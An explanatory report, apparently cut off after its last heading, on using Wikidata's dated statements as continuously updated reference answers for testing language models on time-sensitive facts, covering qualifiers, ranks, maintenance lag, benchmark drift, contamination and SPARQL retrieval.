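# Using Wikidata as a continuously updated ground truth for evaluating factual claims made by AI systems

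## What Wikidata records and how a model is marked against it

Wikidata is a free, multilingual database of facts about people, places, organisations, books, genes and much else. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, hosts it, and the foundation's German chapter, Wikimedia Deutschland, leads its development. It went online on 29 October 2012, and anyone can read or edit it. Its contents are in the public domain under a CC0 dedication, so researchers may copy values, build a test from them and publish it without asking permission.

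Researchers who test large language models use Wikidata as an answer key. A model learns from text written before a cutoff date, and facts such as who runs a company or which club a footballer plays for can change after that date. A fixed answer key goes out of date in the same way. Evaluators who look up answers in Wikidata on the day of the test use a key that other people have kept revising, so they don't have to update it themselves. How far they can trust it depends on what Wikidata contains and who maintains it.

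By October 2026 Wikidata had more than 123 million entries. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, counted 1.62 billion recorded facts in a copy of the database from 1 January 2025. About a third of the entries for things describe scholarly articles, according to The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers. These are now kept separate from the main graph, and an evaluator who asks a model about prime ministers or goalkeepers won't use them.

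Wikidata has few contributors for its size. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology projects, gives 25,203 recent contributors for May 2025, against 117 million entries for things, or about one contributor for every 4,700 entries. Bots do much of the remaining work. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Glossary* describes them as tools that edit without a human decision each time and can add facts and sources or create whole entries. Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022) observe in *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* that editors often create an entry in one concerted effort and then leave it alone. Although Wikidata as a whole is continuously updated, the entry that a question depends on may therefore have gone unedited for months or years.

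### One statement taken apart

Wikidata has an entry, called an item, for the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. Each item has an identifier beginning with Q, which distinguishes it from others with the same name. For example, Q303 is Elvis Presley the singer, and Q610926 is an album called *Elvis Presley*. Each kind of fact is called a property and has an identifier beginning with P, such as P54 for "member of sports team". A property links an item to a value. For Ronaldo and P54, the value is a club, which is also an item, with properties such as head coach and home venue. Computer scientists call this kind of database a knowledge graph, which *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) defines as a graph of data whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent relations between them.

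Item, property and value together make the core of a statement, the unit in which Wikidata records facts. Falquet and Aljalbout write a statement like this:

$$(s, p, v)[q_1 : v_1, \dots, q_n : v_n]$$

Here $s$ is the item, $p$ the property and $v$ the value. The square brackets hold the qualifiers, which are further pairs of a property and a value that attach to the statement and not to the item. Ronaldo first played for Manchester United from 2003 to 2009, the dates in Aaj News' *Factbox* on his career. In simplified form the statement for that spell is:

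(Cristiano Ronaldo, member of sports team, Manchester United)[start time: 2003, end time: 2009]

Start time (P580) and end time (P582) are the qualifiers that matter most for testing models. Without them, the statement that Ronaldo is a member of Manchester United has been false since 2022. The Wikidata Query Service Tutorial's *Statements with Qualifiers* therefore gives poor advice for a footballer's club when it recommends that a statement should still provide useful data without its qualifiers, which are "just there to provide additional information". Falquet and Aljalbout use a better distinction from earlier work by Patel-Schneider, in which contextual qualifiers restrict the circumstances in which a statement holds, while additional qualifiers only supplement it. Start and end times are contextual. Ronaldo also went back to Manchester United in 2021, so his item needs two statements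 with the same property and value, and only the dates distinguish them.

Roughly 20% of the statements in the January 2025 copy had a qualifier, such as a date. Many statements don't need a date because they stay true, for example that one publication cites another. The property for these citations, "cites work", is the most common in Wikidata and had more than 313 million uses in October 2026.

A statement should also have at least one reference to a source that supports it. References are also made up of property-value pairs, usually "stated in" (P248) for a publication or "reference URL" (P854) for a web page. For Ronaldo's move to the Saudi club Al Nassr, an editor could cite Fortune (2022), which reported on 31 December of that year that he had signed for two and a half years. Under Wikidata's guideline *Help:Sources*, most statements should be verifiable in this way, so some have no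 source.

Teaching slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, quote a requirement that Wikibase, the software under Wikidata, "will not be about the truth, but about statements and their references". In the slides' example, Wikidata strictly holds a statement that the writer Douglas Adams lived in London, according to Wikipedia, rather than the fact that he lived there. An evaluator who marks a model against the value and ignores the reference is treating the statement as fact, which the designers chose not to do. This is usually harmless, but the evaluator is responsible for that choice.

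Editors rank each Wikidata statement as preferred, normal or deprecated. According to Wikidata's help page, the rank reflects how current a value is and how well it represents consensus. Rank also affects what a query returns.

### Ground truth and time-sensitive facts

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of answers that an evaluator treats as correct. Each one is a reference answer, against which the evaluator marks one of the model's answers. "Ground truth" is the standard term, though it overstates how reliable a database can be.

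Many facts have a value that never changes, such as Ronaldo's birthplace, Funchal on Madeira. A time-sensitive fact is one whose correct value can change. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same definition for test questions, requiring that the answer is verifiable and will change over time. One of its examples is the most populous country in the world. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, lists the answer as China, but the correct answer is now India.

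Whether a fact is time-sensitive depends on its subject as well as its property. Shrinivasan and Razniewski list Einstein's children among the things that can no longer change, but a living person of thirty may still have children. Tesla's board members can change even though its founders are fixed.

Once a value can change, "the correct answer" has no meaning without a date. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, therefore define ground truth as a function of time. They call a pair of item and property $\phi$ and list its successive holders $h_1, h_2, \dots$, each with a start and an end. The correct answer at time $t$ is then:

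$$a^*(\phi, t) = h_i \quad \text{when} \quad t^{(i)}_{\text{start}} \le t < t^{(i)}_{\text{end}}$$

For Ronaldo's club, the function gives Manchester United in the middle of 2006 and Real Madrid, where the club says he spent nine seasons, in the middle of 2012. For June 2026 it gives Al Nassr, which UEFA's *Cristiano Ronaldo Stats 2026* still listed as his club that month. Because of the signs $\le$ and $<$, the function gives the new value on the day of a change.

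Some facts do not fit this definition. It assumes that periods never overlap, but Ronaldo plays for Portugal as well as for a club, and Wikidata editors enter both teams under the same property, P54. "Which team does Ronaldo play for?" therefore has two true answers on most days of his career, so a careful evaluator asks about his club. Elbadry and colleagues exclude questions that fall in a gap between two holders. They also exclude mid-year changes, because their questions name only a year.

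### From an entry to a mark

An evaluator chooses a Wikidata item and property, retrieves the value on the day of the test, asks the model for it, and compares the model's answer with the retrieved value.

The first step is to choose an item and a property, because everything else depends on them. *PAT-Questions* (Meem, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) contains 6,172 questions about the present, made by putting pairs such as Ronaldo and "member of sports team", with their Wikidata identifiers already attached, into templates. One template is "Which team does {s} play for currently?", where {s} stands for the item's name. A second asks for the team before the current one. Others join two facts, as in a question about the head coach of Ronaldo's current team, where either fact can change without the other. Elbadry and colleagues used only four properties: head of government, head coach, chair and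 owner. They chose these partly because the holders change often and partly because Wikidata dates them to the day. That is sensible, but it probably makes Wikidata look better maintained than it is overall, since editors are likely to take more care of facts with exact dates.

The evaluator requests the current value of P54 on Ronaldo's item by sending Wikidata a query in SPARQL, the query language it uses. Meem and colleagues store a query with every question. The item and the property stay the same when the club changes, so the evaluator can run the same query years later and get the new club. Elbadry and colleagues instead fetched the complete list of holders with their dates from a snapshot, a copy of the whole database as it stood on 27 April 2026. The full list takes little extra effort to fetch and is useful for marking.

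The evaluator then puts the question to the model, and small choices in wording affect what the test measures. Some evaluators leave a gap for the model to fill, as in DyKnow, a test that Mousavi and colleagues published in 2024. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) gives an example of DyKnow's phrasing, "The president of Italy is" followed by a blank. Meem and colleagues ask a direct question and tell the model to answer in a few words, which makes the comparison easier. The word "currently" causes problems because a model without access to a clock cannot know the date of the test. When Meem and colleagues marked open-source models against the values of December 2021, they put "Assume it is now December 2021" in front of the question. The evaluator must also decide whether the model may consult documents. The test measures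 what the model retains from training and, if documents are allowed, how well the system searches and reads.

A model may write "Man United" where Wikidata's label is "Manchester United F.C.", which makes answers harder to compare. Wikidata items also carry aliases, and Meem and colleagues fetch all of them along with the answer. An evaluator who has the earlier values can also separate outdated answers from other errors. DyKnow marks answers as correct, outdated or incorrect, and Elbadry and colleagues likewise check whether the model named the current holder, a past holder or nobody on the list. In June 2026, "Al Nassr" was a correct answer about Ronaldo's club, "Juventus", one of his former clubs, was outdated, and "Benfica", where he never played, was incorrect.

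The simplest score is the share of answers that match:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

$N$ is the number of questions, $\hat{y}_i$ the model's answer to question $i$, and $y_i$ the reference answer. $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so 150 matches in 200 questions give a score of 75%. The formula does not include the real-world answer, which Jiang and colleagues look up on the web and denote $y_i^*$. The score therefore measures agreement with Wikidata, and it measures accuracy only to the extent that $y_i$ and $y_i^*$ coincide.

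### When a fact became true and when somebody entered it

One reason they may not coincide is delay. The valid time of a fact is when it became true in the world. Its recording time is when somebody entered it in Wikidata; database researchers say "transaction time". Shrinivasan and Razniewski put both into their notation and write a fact as five terms, $(s, p, o, t_v, t_a)$, where $o$ is the value, $t_v$ the valid time and $t_a$ the recording time. Their illustration is Ronaldo's residence: Madrid, true from 2010, in the database from 2012. (The years are only for illustration. Wikidata accepted no statements of any kind before February 2013.)

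Maintenance lag is the difference between the two:

$$\text{lag} = t_a - t_v = 2012 - 2010 = 2 \text{ years}$$

Anyone who had looked up the residence in 2011 would have found either nothing or a stale value, meaning one the database still lists as current after it has stopped being true. Whole years are a crude measure of this lag, because a fact with valid time 2018 and recording time 2018 has a calculated lag of zero even if it was recorded eleven months late.

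Recording time is always available because the software timestamps every edit. Valid time exists only where an editor has entered a start time, so Shrinivasan and Razniewski allow it to be empty. A transfer between clubs needs two edits, one to add the new club and one to put an end time on the old one. Until somebody adds the end time, the item shows two current clubs. The lag is negative if an editor enters an appointment before it takes effect.

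The lag between a change in the world and the Wikidata edit that records it affects a model's score only when a test falls between the two. A long lag doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was careless. Ronaldo joined Real Madrid in 2009, before Wikidata existed, so every statement about that move is at least three and a half years late, but the delay affected no model's score.

Delay is one of four ways a reference answer can fail. The value may be missing. Hogan and colleagues explain that a graph represents incomplete information by omitting the edge, although Wikidata also has markers for values that are unknown or do not exist. The value may be disputed, with two statements that give different values, each backed by a reputable source. It may be wrong from the start because an editor made a mistake, a bot copied an error from another database or a vandal entered a false value before the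 test was run. Or it may be out of date, in which case a model that names a player's new club is marked wrong and one that names the old club is marked right.

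## Fixed and live reference answers compared

An evaluator worried about Wikidata's delays could look up each answer once and keep it fixed. Most benchmarks, which are published sets of test questions, work this way. Anyone can rerun such a test, and models tested years apart are graded against the same answers. The case for live answers depends on how quickly fixed answers become outdated and on the drawbacks of letting answers change.

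### How much of a fixed answer key goes out of date

Jiang and colleagues measured the decay in five popular benchmarks: TriviaQA, BoolQ (yes/no questions, each with a short passage to read), Natural Questions, TruthfulQA and SelfAware. Most of the questions have answers that never change, so the team first had to find the time-sensitive ones. They had Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, classify every question three times and used the majority verdict. Three researchers then labelled 150 questions by hand. The model's verdicts were right for 90% of these, and its only mistakes were flagging questions that were not time-sensitive. The published scores imply that this happened with about one in six of the questions it flagged.

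A program collected the current facts on 18 and 19 July 2025. It searched Wikipedia and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to extract an answer. Where Wikipedia had nothing suitable, the program split the question into smaller ones and ran up to 15 Google searches, stopping once Qwen rated the evidence sufficient. Only 22.3% of the questions were answered from Wikipedia. Experts checked 105 of the retrieved answers and found 89.5% of them accurate.

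Eight models were then tested: four of Meta's Llama models, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Mistral's Ministral-8B and GPT-4o-mini. All are small and date from 2023 or 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the age of the reference answers doesn't depend on which models are tested.

Each time-sensitive question $i$ now had three answers: the benchmark's $y_i$, the current one $y_i^*$ and the model's $\hat{y}_i$. For a benchmark with $n$ such questions, the Dataset Drift Score is the share whose reference answer no longer matches the current one:

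$$\text{DDS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[y_i \neq y_i^*]$$

The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share on which the model gave the current answer and lost the mark because the benchmark had a different one:

$$\text{EMR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^* \wedge \hat{y}_i \neq y_i]$$

The Temporal Alignment Gap is the model's score against current facts minus its score against the benchmark:

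$$\text{TAG} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i^*] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]\right)$$

The published results are as follows, with the last two columns as shares of the time-sensitive questions:

| Benchmark | Year | Questions | Time-sensitive | Drift score | Misleading rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 11,313 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 9.2% to 19.9% |
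| BoolQ | 2019 | 3,270 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 7.6% to 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 7,830 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 9.5% to 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 817 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 8.1% to 23.1% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 2,475 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 10.5% to 22.5% |

The drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions are almost certainly wrong. They equal Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against current facts on the same benchmarks to two decimals, so they were probably copied by mistake. They also conflict with GPT-4o-mini's results. On BoolQ, 77.8% of GPT-4o-mini's answers matched the current facts, including 17.1% that contradicted the benchmark. The remaining 60.7% matched both, so at most 39.3% of the reference answers can have drifted. On Natural Questions, 24.1% of its answers matched only the current facts and 11.0% matched only the benchmark, so drift must be at least 35%.

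Drift scores for the other three benchmarks range from 28% to 37%, so a fair estimate is that about a third of time-sensitive reference answers have become outdated. The estimate is rough because the score also counts search errors and reference answers that were wrong from the start.

On Natural Questions, the old key wrongly failed 24.1% of GPT-4o-mini's answers and wrongly passed 11.0%, and the gap is the difference, about 13 points. Only 37.0% of the model's answers were up to date, and the benchmark marked nearly two thirds of those wrong. Of the 40 pairings of model and benchmark, 32 had a misleading rate above 10% and 28 had a positive gap.

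The direction of the gap differed between models, which matters more than its average size. Against BoolQ's own answers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.0% on the time-sensitive questions and Qwen2.5-14B scored 59.1%. Against current facts, Llama fell to 57.6% and Qwen rose to 63.8%. Evaluators could tolerate an outdated answer key that lowered every model's score by the same amount, but this one put the two models in the wrong order.

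A peer reviewer of the paper objected that the drift looks much smaller when measured across the whole benchmark. Multiplying the share of time-sensitive questions by the drift score gives 0.8% of TriviaQA, 2.5% of Natural Questions, 3.2% of SelfAware, 7.2% of TruthfulQA and 8.8% of BoolQ. With drift of at most 39%, BoolQ's figure drops to 5.4%. Jiang and colleagues replied that their measures concern errors within the time-sensitive part, and that a small total does not help a model that is marked wrong for correct answers. I agree with the reviewer about TriviaQA's overall score, which even the worst misleading rate lowers by less than half a point.

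 For a test made up entirely of time-sensitive questions, as most tests built on Wikidata are, the authors' figures are the relevant ones.

### Web search and Wikidata as sources of current facts

None of these current facts came from Wikidata. Web search covers more than Wikidata does, since it can answer questions about nearly anything that somebody has written about. For example, one BoolQ question is whether viewers have to pay to use the ITV Hub, a British streaming service, and Wikidata is unlikely to have a property for that. But search costs money. In their reply to the reviewer, Jiang and colleagues put the cost for the 798 time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions at $49.53, or about six cents each, nearly all of it search fees.

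The weak point of the search method is that a language model has to read prose and decide the answer. The prompt told Qwen to accept evidence "even if the data is not the most recent", an odd instruction for a program meant to find current facts. A Wikidata query returns an identifier, so there is no prose to interpret. However, *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) notes that Wikidata updates commonly follow Wikipedia updates, so a Wikipedia article may have a new value before Wikidata does.

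Some facts change too fast for either a fixed answer key or Wikidata. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, object that benchmarks built on Wikidata or similar sources cover only what those sources hold. Each of their 320 Chinese questions comes with a short program that visits an official website during the test and extracts the answer, such as Beijing's average temperature over the past three days. These programs break when a website changes its layout and then need repair. For facts about heads of government and football clubs, a Wikidata query is simpler and probably good enough.

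### Keeping answers current by hand

People can also update a benchmark themselves, as they did with two well-known ones. *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) replaced its questions every Saturday at 3 a.m. GMT with about 30 multiple-choice questions from the news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. Journalists had already written the questions, so the researchers only had to run a script and supervise it. Even so, Wu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the benchmark had barely changed recently.

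*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a benchmark of 600 questions that stay the same while their answers are revised. Researchers and freelancers wrote the questions, and each has a date for its next review. To keep updates manageable, they left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week.

FreshQA was maintained for longer than RealTime QA. *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of tests for false statements by language models, describes FreshQA as the more regularly maintained of the two. The project's page, FreshLLMs, lists 35 dated versions between 26 February and 28 October 2024, almost one a week, and five people who helped with the updates. A copy of that page at Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, includes a version from 6 May 2025.

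A small team can keep 600 answers current for at least a couple of years. It can also write questions that no database query would produce. A quarter of FreshQA's questions rest on a false premise, such as one asking in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play. But a small team can't easily maintain 6,000 answers, the scale of PAT-Questions, without Wikidata.

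### Contamination and facts newer than the model

Updating also helps with contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's test data ends up in a model's training data, so that the model can recall answers it was supposed to work out. Publishing fresh questions doesn't fully prevent this, because a new question may be about an old fact.

Wu and colleagues used Wikidata's dates to select facts that are themselves new. From a snapshot of 5 August 2024, they took common properties such as sports team and position held, grouped the statements that share an item and a property, and sorted each group by start time. Suppose a model's training data ends at $t_1$ and the present is $t_2$. A new value $v'$ qualifies when

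$$t_1 < t_{\text{start}}(v') \le t_2 \quad \text{and} \quad v' \neq v$$

where $v$ is the value before the cutoff. For Lionel Messi and a cutoff in early 2023, $v$ is Paris Saint-Germain and $v'$ is Inter Miami. The second condition excludes players who have gone back to their old club, since a model could get those right from memory. Vu and colleagues give a real case of such luck: *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and was again the latest winner when they wrote, so a model trained in 2021 could be right by accident.

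A model's training data doesn't include facts from after its cutoff, so the test has to supply them. Wu and colleagues searched the revision history of the relevant Wikipedia article for a version saved after the change, and kept it if its summary contained both the item and the new value. They gave the model this article with the question. Annotators checked 200 questions and judged about 97% of the answers accurate given the article, though this check would not catch an error that appears in both Wikipedia and Wikidata.

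Twelve models answered questions about facts that had changed before or after their training cutoffs, and most did worse on the later changes. GPT-4o-mini's scores held steady until its cutoff in October 2023 and then fell. When a multiple-choice version included the outdated answer as an option, Mistral-Nemo's share of correct choices fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, and its share of outdated choices rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. Wu and colleagues conclude that memory had inflated the earlier scores. That is plausible, but the effect is modest, and some models' scores began to fall before their cutoff, perhaps because little had yet been written about the most recent events.

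The guarantee that a model wasn't trained on a fact depends on the model's cutoff date and the fact's start time in Wikidata. Wu and colleagues had to estimate the cutoff of three of the twelve models, and Vu and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been exposed to text from after their stated cutoffs. News can also precede a start time. Ronaldo's signing for Al Nassr was public on 31 December 2022, so a model with a cutoff that night could have been trained on news of a move that an editor dates to January 2023.

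When a test measures what a model knows, a fact's presence in the training data is not contamination, because the model has to have learned the fact somewhere. AntiLeakBench avoids contamination by testing reading instead of knowledge. Live answers are less useful for testing knowledge, because a model that has memorised last year's published answer key will fail only on questions whose answers have since changed.

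### What happened to Freebase

An evaluator who relies on a database to keep reference answers current depends on that database's survival. Before Wikidata, researchers mostly used Freebase, which opened to the public in 2007 and which Google acquired in 2010 along with the company behind it. It grew to more than 2.4 billion facts about 44 million subjects, according to UMBC. On 16 December 2014, Google's Jason Douglas announced on the Freebase mailing list that it would close, and recommended Wikidata as a better home for such a project (Douglas, 2014, *Announcement*). Editing was to stop at the end of March 2015, and the query service closed on 2 May 2016 (Douglas, 2016, *So long and thanks for all the data!*). Google left copies for download but now describes them as "substantially out of date" (*Data Dumps*).

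Researchers kept using benchmarks built on Freebase. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) counted around 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 that relied on WebQuestionsSP, ComplexWebQuestions or both. They checked samples by hand and found that only 52% of the WebQuestionsSP answers and 49% of the ComplexWebQuestions answers were correct. For example, WebQuestionsSP lists Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru, but he left office in 2016.

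Age explains only some of the errors in fixed reference answers. For example, WebQuestionsSP gives "2005" as the place where Andy Murray started playing tennis, which was wrong from the start. FreeBaseQA draws on the same discontinued database, yet 98.7% of its sampled answers were correct, probably because the answers to its simple trivia questions seldom depend on the date.

Moving a benchmark to a new database is laborious. In *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) transferred WebQuestionsSP to Wikidata under the name WikiWebQuestions. Software converted about 60% of the questions, and one of the researchers did the rest by hand. The team dropped 9%, some because Wikidata lacked the information, such as countries' trade partners. They report that the answers to most of the questions had changed over time.

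Wikidata is better protected from closure than Freebase was, because a non-profit hosts it. If it did close, its facts would survive in public snapshots, as Freebase's did, but the editing that is the reason to use it would stop. A careful evaluator therefore stores each question in plain language alongside its query, so that someone can look up the answer elsewhere later.

### Scores from different days

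Even when the database is working properly, live answers have the drawback that a model's score can change when the model hasn't, which doesn't happen with fixed answers. Suppose a model without web access answers 200 questions in January and gets 160 right, a score of 80%. By July, 30 of the 200 values have changed, including 24 that the model had right. The model gives the same answers but now gets 136 right, so its score falls 12 points to 68%.

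In general, if a model had $C$ answers right out of $N$, the new score is

$$\text{score}' = \frac{C - c + g}{N}$$

where $c$ is the number of right answers that the changes have made wrong, and $g$ the number of wrong answers that they have made right. Here it is $(160 - 24 + 0)/200$. The term $g$ is usually small, but it isn't always zero. When Ronaldo returned to Manchester United in 2021, a model that still had him there from his first spell became right.

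Suppose a second model takes the test in July and scores 74%. It looks worse than the first model, whose published score is 80%, but it scores six points higher when both are marked on the same day.

The simplest remedy is to mark every model on the same day, as Vu and colleagues did on 26 April 2023. They also advise testing as soon as possible after a new version of FreshQA comes out. A model without web access doesn't need to be run again for this. If the evaluator has kept its January answers, they can mark them against the July values in minutes, even after the developer has withdrawn the model. The exception is a prompt that includes the current date, because the date may change the model's answer.

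Other researchers can check the result only if they can recover the reference answers. They can do this from a stored snapshot or from a file with the 200 values and the date of the query. Wikidata numbers each saved revision of an item, so an evaluator can also record the revision number beside the value, which lets anyone open that version of the item. For a question that combines two facts, the evaluator needs to record a revision number for each item involved.

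Stored answers make a test repeatable, but they turn it back into a fixed benchmark. A model released in July and marked against January's snapshot loses points for correct answers that reflect changes since January. Putting the date in the question doesn't reliably fix this. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) tied 1,913 Japanese claims to a fixed reference time and found that only some of six models adjusted their verdicts when given that time. A stored snapshot is therefore suitable for checking an old result, but to rank models it is better to mark them all on the same day.

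Reporting changed and unchanged facts apart makes the cause of a fall visible:

| | Right in January | Right in July |
|---|---|---|
| 170 unchanged facts | 136 (80%) | 136 (80%) |
| 30 changed facts | 24 (80%) | 0 (0%) |
| All 200 | 160 (80%) | 136 (68%) |

The two rows above the overall 68% show that the model is as accurate as ever on facts it could have learned but has no information about later events. The overall figure alone would make it look mediocre. Real differences are smaller. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) cites evolveQA, a benchmark built from dated reports by Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the World Health Organization, on which accuracy fell by 6% to 31% on facts that had changed.

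The unchanged facts should be similar in kind to the changed ones. If they are mostly birthplaces and the changed ones are mostly football clubs, a difference in accuracy may reflect the kind of question as much as the change. *ViAdminShift* (2026) avoids this problem by using a single event, Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, and comparing the units that the reform altered with those it didn't. It also stores the old answers. An evaluator using Wikidata can do much the same by comparing players who changed clubs with players who could have moved but stayed. However, the changed group is often small. With 30 facts and a true accuracy of 50%, chance can shift the measured accuracy by about 18 percentage points either way.

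### Models that can look up the reference answer

Everything so far assumes that the model answers from memory. Many models now search the web, including Wikidata, so a model may open Ronaldo's item, read the value of P54 and return exactly what the evaluator's query returned.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) sorts such leaks by severity. In the mildest, search results reveal the benchmark's name or question numbers. A more serious leak reveals a page that was used to write the question, and the worst reveals the question and its answer together, so the system can just copy the answer. A Wikidata item belongs in the middle category. If the test is whether a system can find a current fact, reading Wikidata is a legitimate way to do it. But agreement with Wikidata is then no longer independent evidence of accuracy, because a system that copies an outdated value from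 Wikidata is still marked correct.

Blocking Wikidata during the test helps somewhat, although other sites may copy its contents freely. Evaluators learn more by logging which pages the system opened, reporting the answers that came from Wikidata separately, and checking a sample of those answers against an official source.

These tests remain hard for systems with web access. In RealTime QA's first year, GPT-3 with Google search chose the right option 66.5% of the time, against 44.9% from memory. An analysis of the written answers from the first six weeks found 52% correct, 34% wrong because the search had failed, and 13% wrong because the model had misread the search results. Zhou and colleagues tested much newer systems, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, on their fast-changing questions, and the best scored about 46%. In a fifth of the failures, the system relied on the snippets in the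 search results and never opened the page. A score with web access mostly measures searching, so an evaluator should report it in a separate column from a score from memory.

Old documents can push a model towards outdated answers. When Jiang and colleagues gave models BoolQ's original passages, GPT-4o-mini's gap went from 4.4 points in favour of current facts to 14.9 points in favour of the benchmark's old answers. A search that returns an old article could plausibly have the same effect.

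Timing also matters more, because both the web and the reference answer can change during the test. Kasai and colleagues found that results got markedly worse when the search ran more than about a day after the questions appeared. Zhou and colleagues run the model and the program that fetches the answer at the same moment. An evaluator can get close to this by querying Wikidata just before and just after the model answers, and discarding any question whose value changed in between.

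## Retrieving the current value

An evaluator who wants the current value of a fact from Wikidata has to decide where to send the request and which of the item's statements to accept. Choosing the statement causes more errors, because an item often lists former holders of a post alongside the present one, and a query that looks sensible can return the wrong person.

### Where to send the request

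Most evaluators use the Wikidata Query Service, which accepts SPARQL queries from a web page or a program. It covers only the main graph, which excludes scholarly articles. The main graph has over 70 million items, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikidata API*. Engineers switched off an older address that included the articles on 20 January 2026, according to *Decommission WDQS full graph endpoint (wdqs2009)* on Phabricator, Wikimedia's public task tracker.

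The Wikidata Query Service stops any query after 60 seconds, according to MediaWiki's *Wikidata Query Service/User Manual*. Each client gets 60 seconds of processing time and up to 30 failing queries per minute, and each internet address can run five queries at once. A client that exceeds its allowance receives error code 429 and has to wait. These limits hardly affect a benchmark that looks up one item at a time. If each query took a tenth of a second, an evaluator could refresh all 6,172 answers in PAT-Questions in just over ten minutes.

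Wikidata's query service can introduce errors into the reference answers in two ways that are easy to miss. It sends results as it finds them, so a response can break off midway, and a careless script may then record that Wikidata has no value. It may also answer a repeated request from a cache if the script used GET, the usual method for short queries, but it doesn't cache POST requests. An evaluator who queries just before and just after the model answers should therefore use POST, because two cached results would agree even if the value had changed.

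An evaluator who already knows an item's identifier can retrieve the item without SPARQL. The Linked Data Interface returns a whole item as JSON, or an older version if the request includes a revision number. The Action API returns up to 50 items per request, so 3,000 companies take 60 requests. For an item's present state, Wikidata's *Data access* recommends the Linked Data Interface because it is probably faster. With either route, the evaluator's own program has to pick the current statement from the full list of statements.

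Snapshots suit large tests and tests that others must be able to repeat. Wikidata advises against using them for current data because they take so long to export. Reusing a live query on a snapshot can also produce errors, because many queries compare dates with `NOW()`, the time at which the query runs. Suppose a snapshot from April records that a chief executive will leave in May, and an evaluator queries it in December. The query excludes the chief executive because May has passed, and it returns no one because the snapshot doesn't list a successor. The evaluator should replace `NOW()` with the date of the snapshot.

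The query service's database software, Blazegraph, has had no maintenance since Amazon acquired it in 2018. Wikidata's *SPARQL query service/WDQS backend update/Backend Replacement* reports about one serious incident a week and proposes replacing Blazegraph with QLever. The Signpost expects the move by summer 2027. Some stored queries will then need rewriting, including those in PAT-Questions, which fetch names through Wikidata's label service. *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (Walter and Bast, 2026) notes that this service is not part of standard SPARQL. Engineers on Wikimedia Phabricator have tools to help with the conversion, so the rewriting is only a minor problem.

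### The short form and the full form

A SPARQL query is a pattern with gaps in it. Words that begin with a question mark are variables, and the service returns every set of values that makes the pattern match the database. In the short form, one line is enough to find the capital (P36) of the United States (Q30):

```sparql
wd:Q30 wdt:P36 ?capital .
```

The prefix `wd:` introduces an item, and `wdt:` links it directly to a value. Wikidata lists New York, Philadelphia and Washington as capitals of the United States, since all three have been the capital at some time. A query using `wdt:` returns only Washington, because it selects only the highest-ranked value.

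If any statement for the property has preferred rank, the short form returns only the preferred statements. Otherwise, it returns all those with normal rank. It never returns deprecated statements. The UMBC course notes give these rules, and Wikimedia's code documentation, *TruthyStatementRdfBuilder*, likewise defines the "best" statements for a property as those with the highest rank that isn't deprecated.

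The full form goes through the statement itself:

```sparql
wd:Q30 p:P36 ?entry .
?entry ps:P36 ?capital .
?entry pq:P580 ?start .
?entry wikibase:rank ?rank .
```

Here `p:` finds each statement, `ps:` reads its value and `pq:` reads a qualifier, in this case the start time. The last line reads the rank. This form matches statements of every rank, including deprecated ones, unless the query filters them out. According to Wikimedia's *RDF binding*, the full snapshot likewise contains every statement, whatever its rank, while the "truthy" snapshot contains only what the short form would return.

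The full form returns dates and ranks only if the evaluator adds a line for each. Each of these lines is also a condition, so the query above silently drops any statement without a start time. Putting the start time line inside `OPTIONAL { }` keeps those statements.

The best-ranked value may be out of date. Wikidata tells editors to give a city's current mayor preferred rank, but they don't have to, and the rank doesn't update automatically. When a new mayor takes office, an editor has to add the new mayor, close the old entry, and move the preferred rank. "Best" also means only the highest rank present, so a statement with normal rank can qualify. A user on Wikimedia Phabricator was puzzled to find that the query service had flagged one as best-ranked.

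Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Single best value* uses a short query to find the current mayor of Berlin. The same page warns that the most likely fault in such data is several statements with normal rank and none with preferred rank. The query would then return former mayors too. Some question sets use only the short form. Walter and Bast found no statement or qualifier patterns in the 27,924 queries of SimpleQuestions, whose questions each need a single fact.

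### How Meem and colleagues built PAT-Questions

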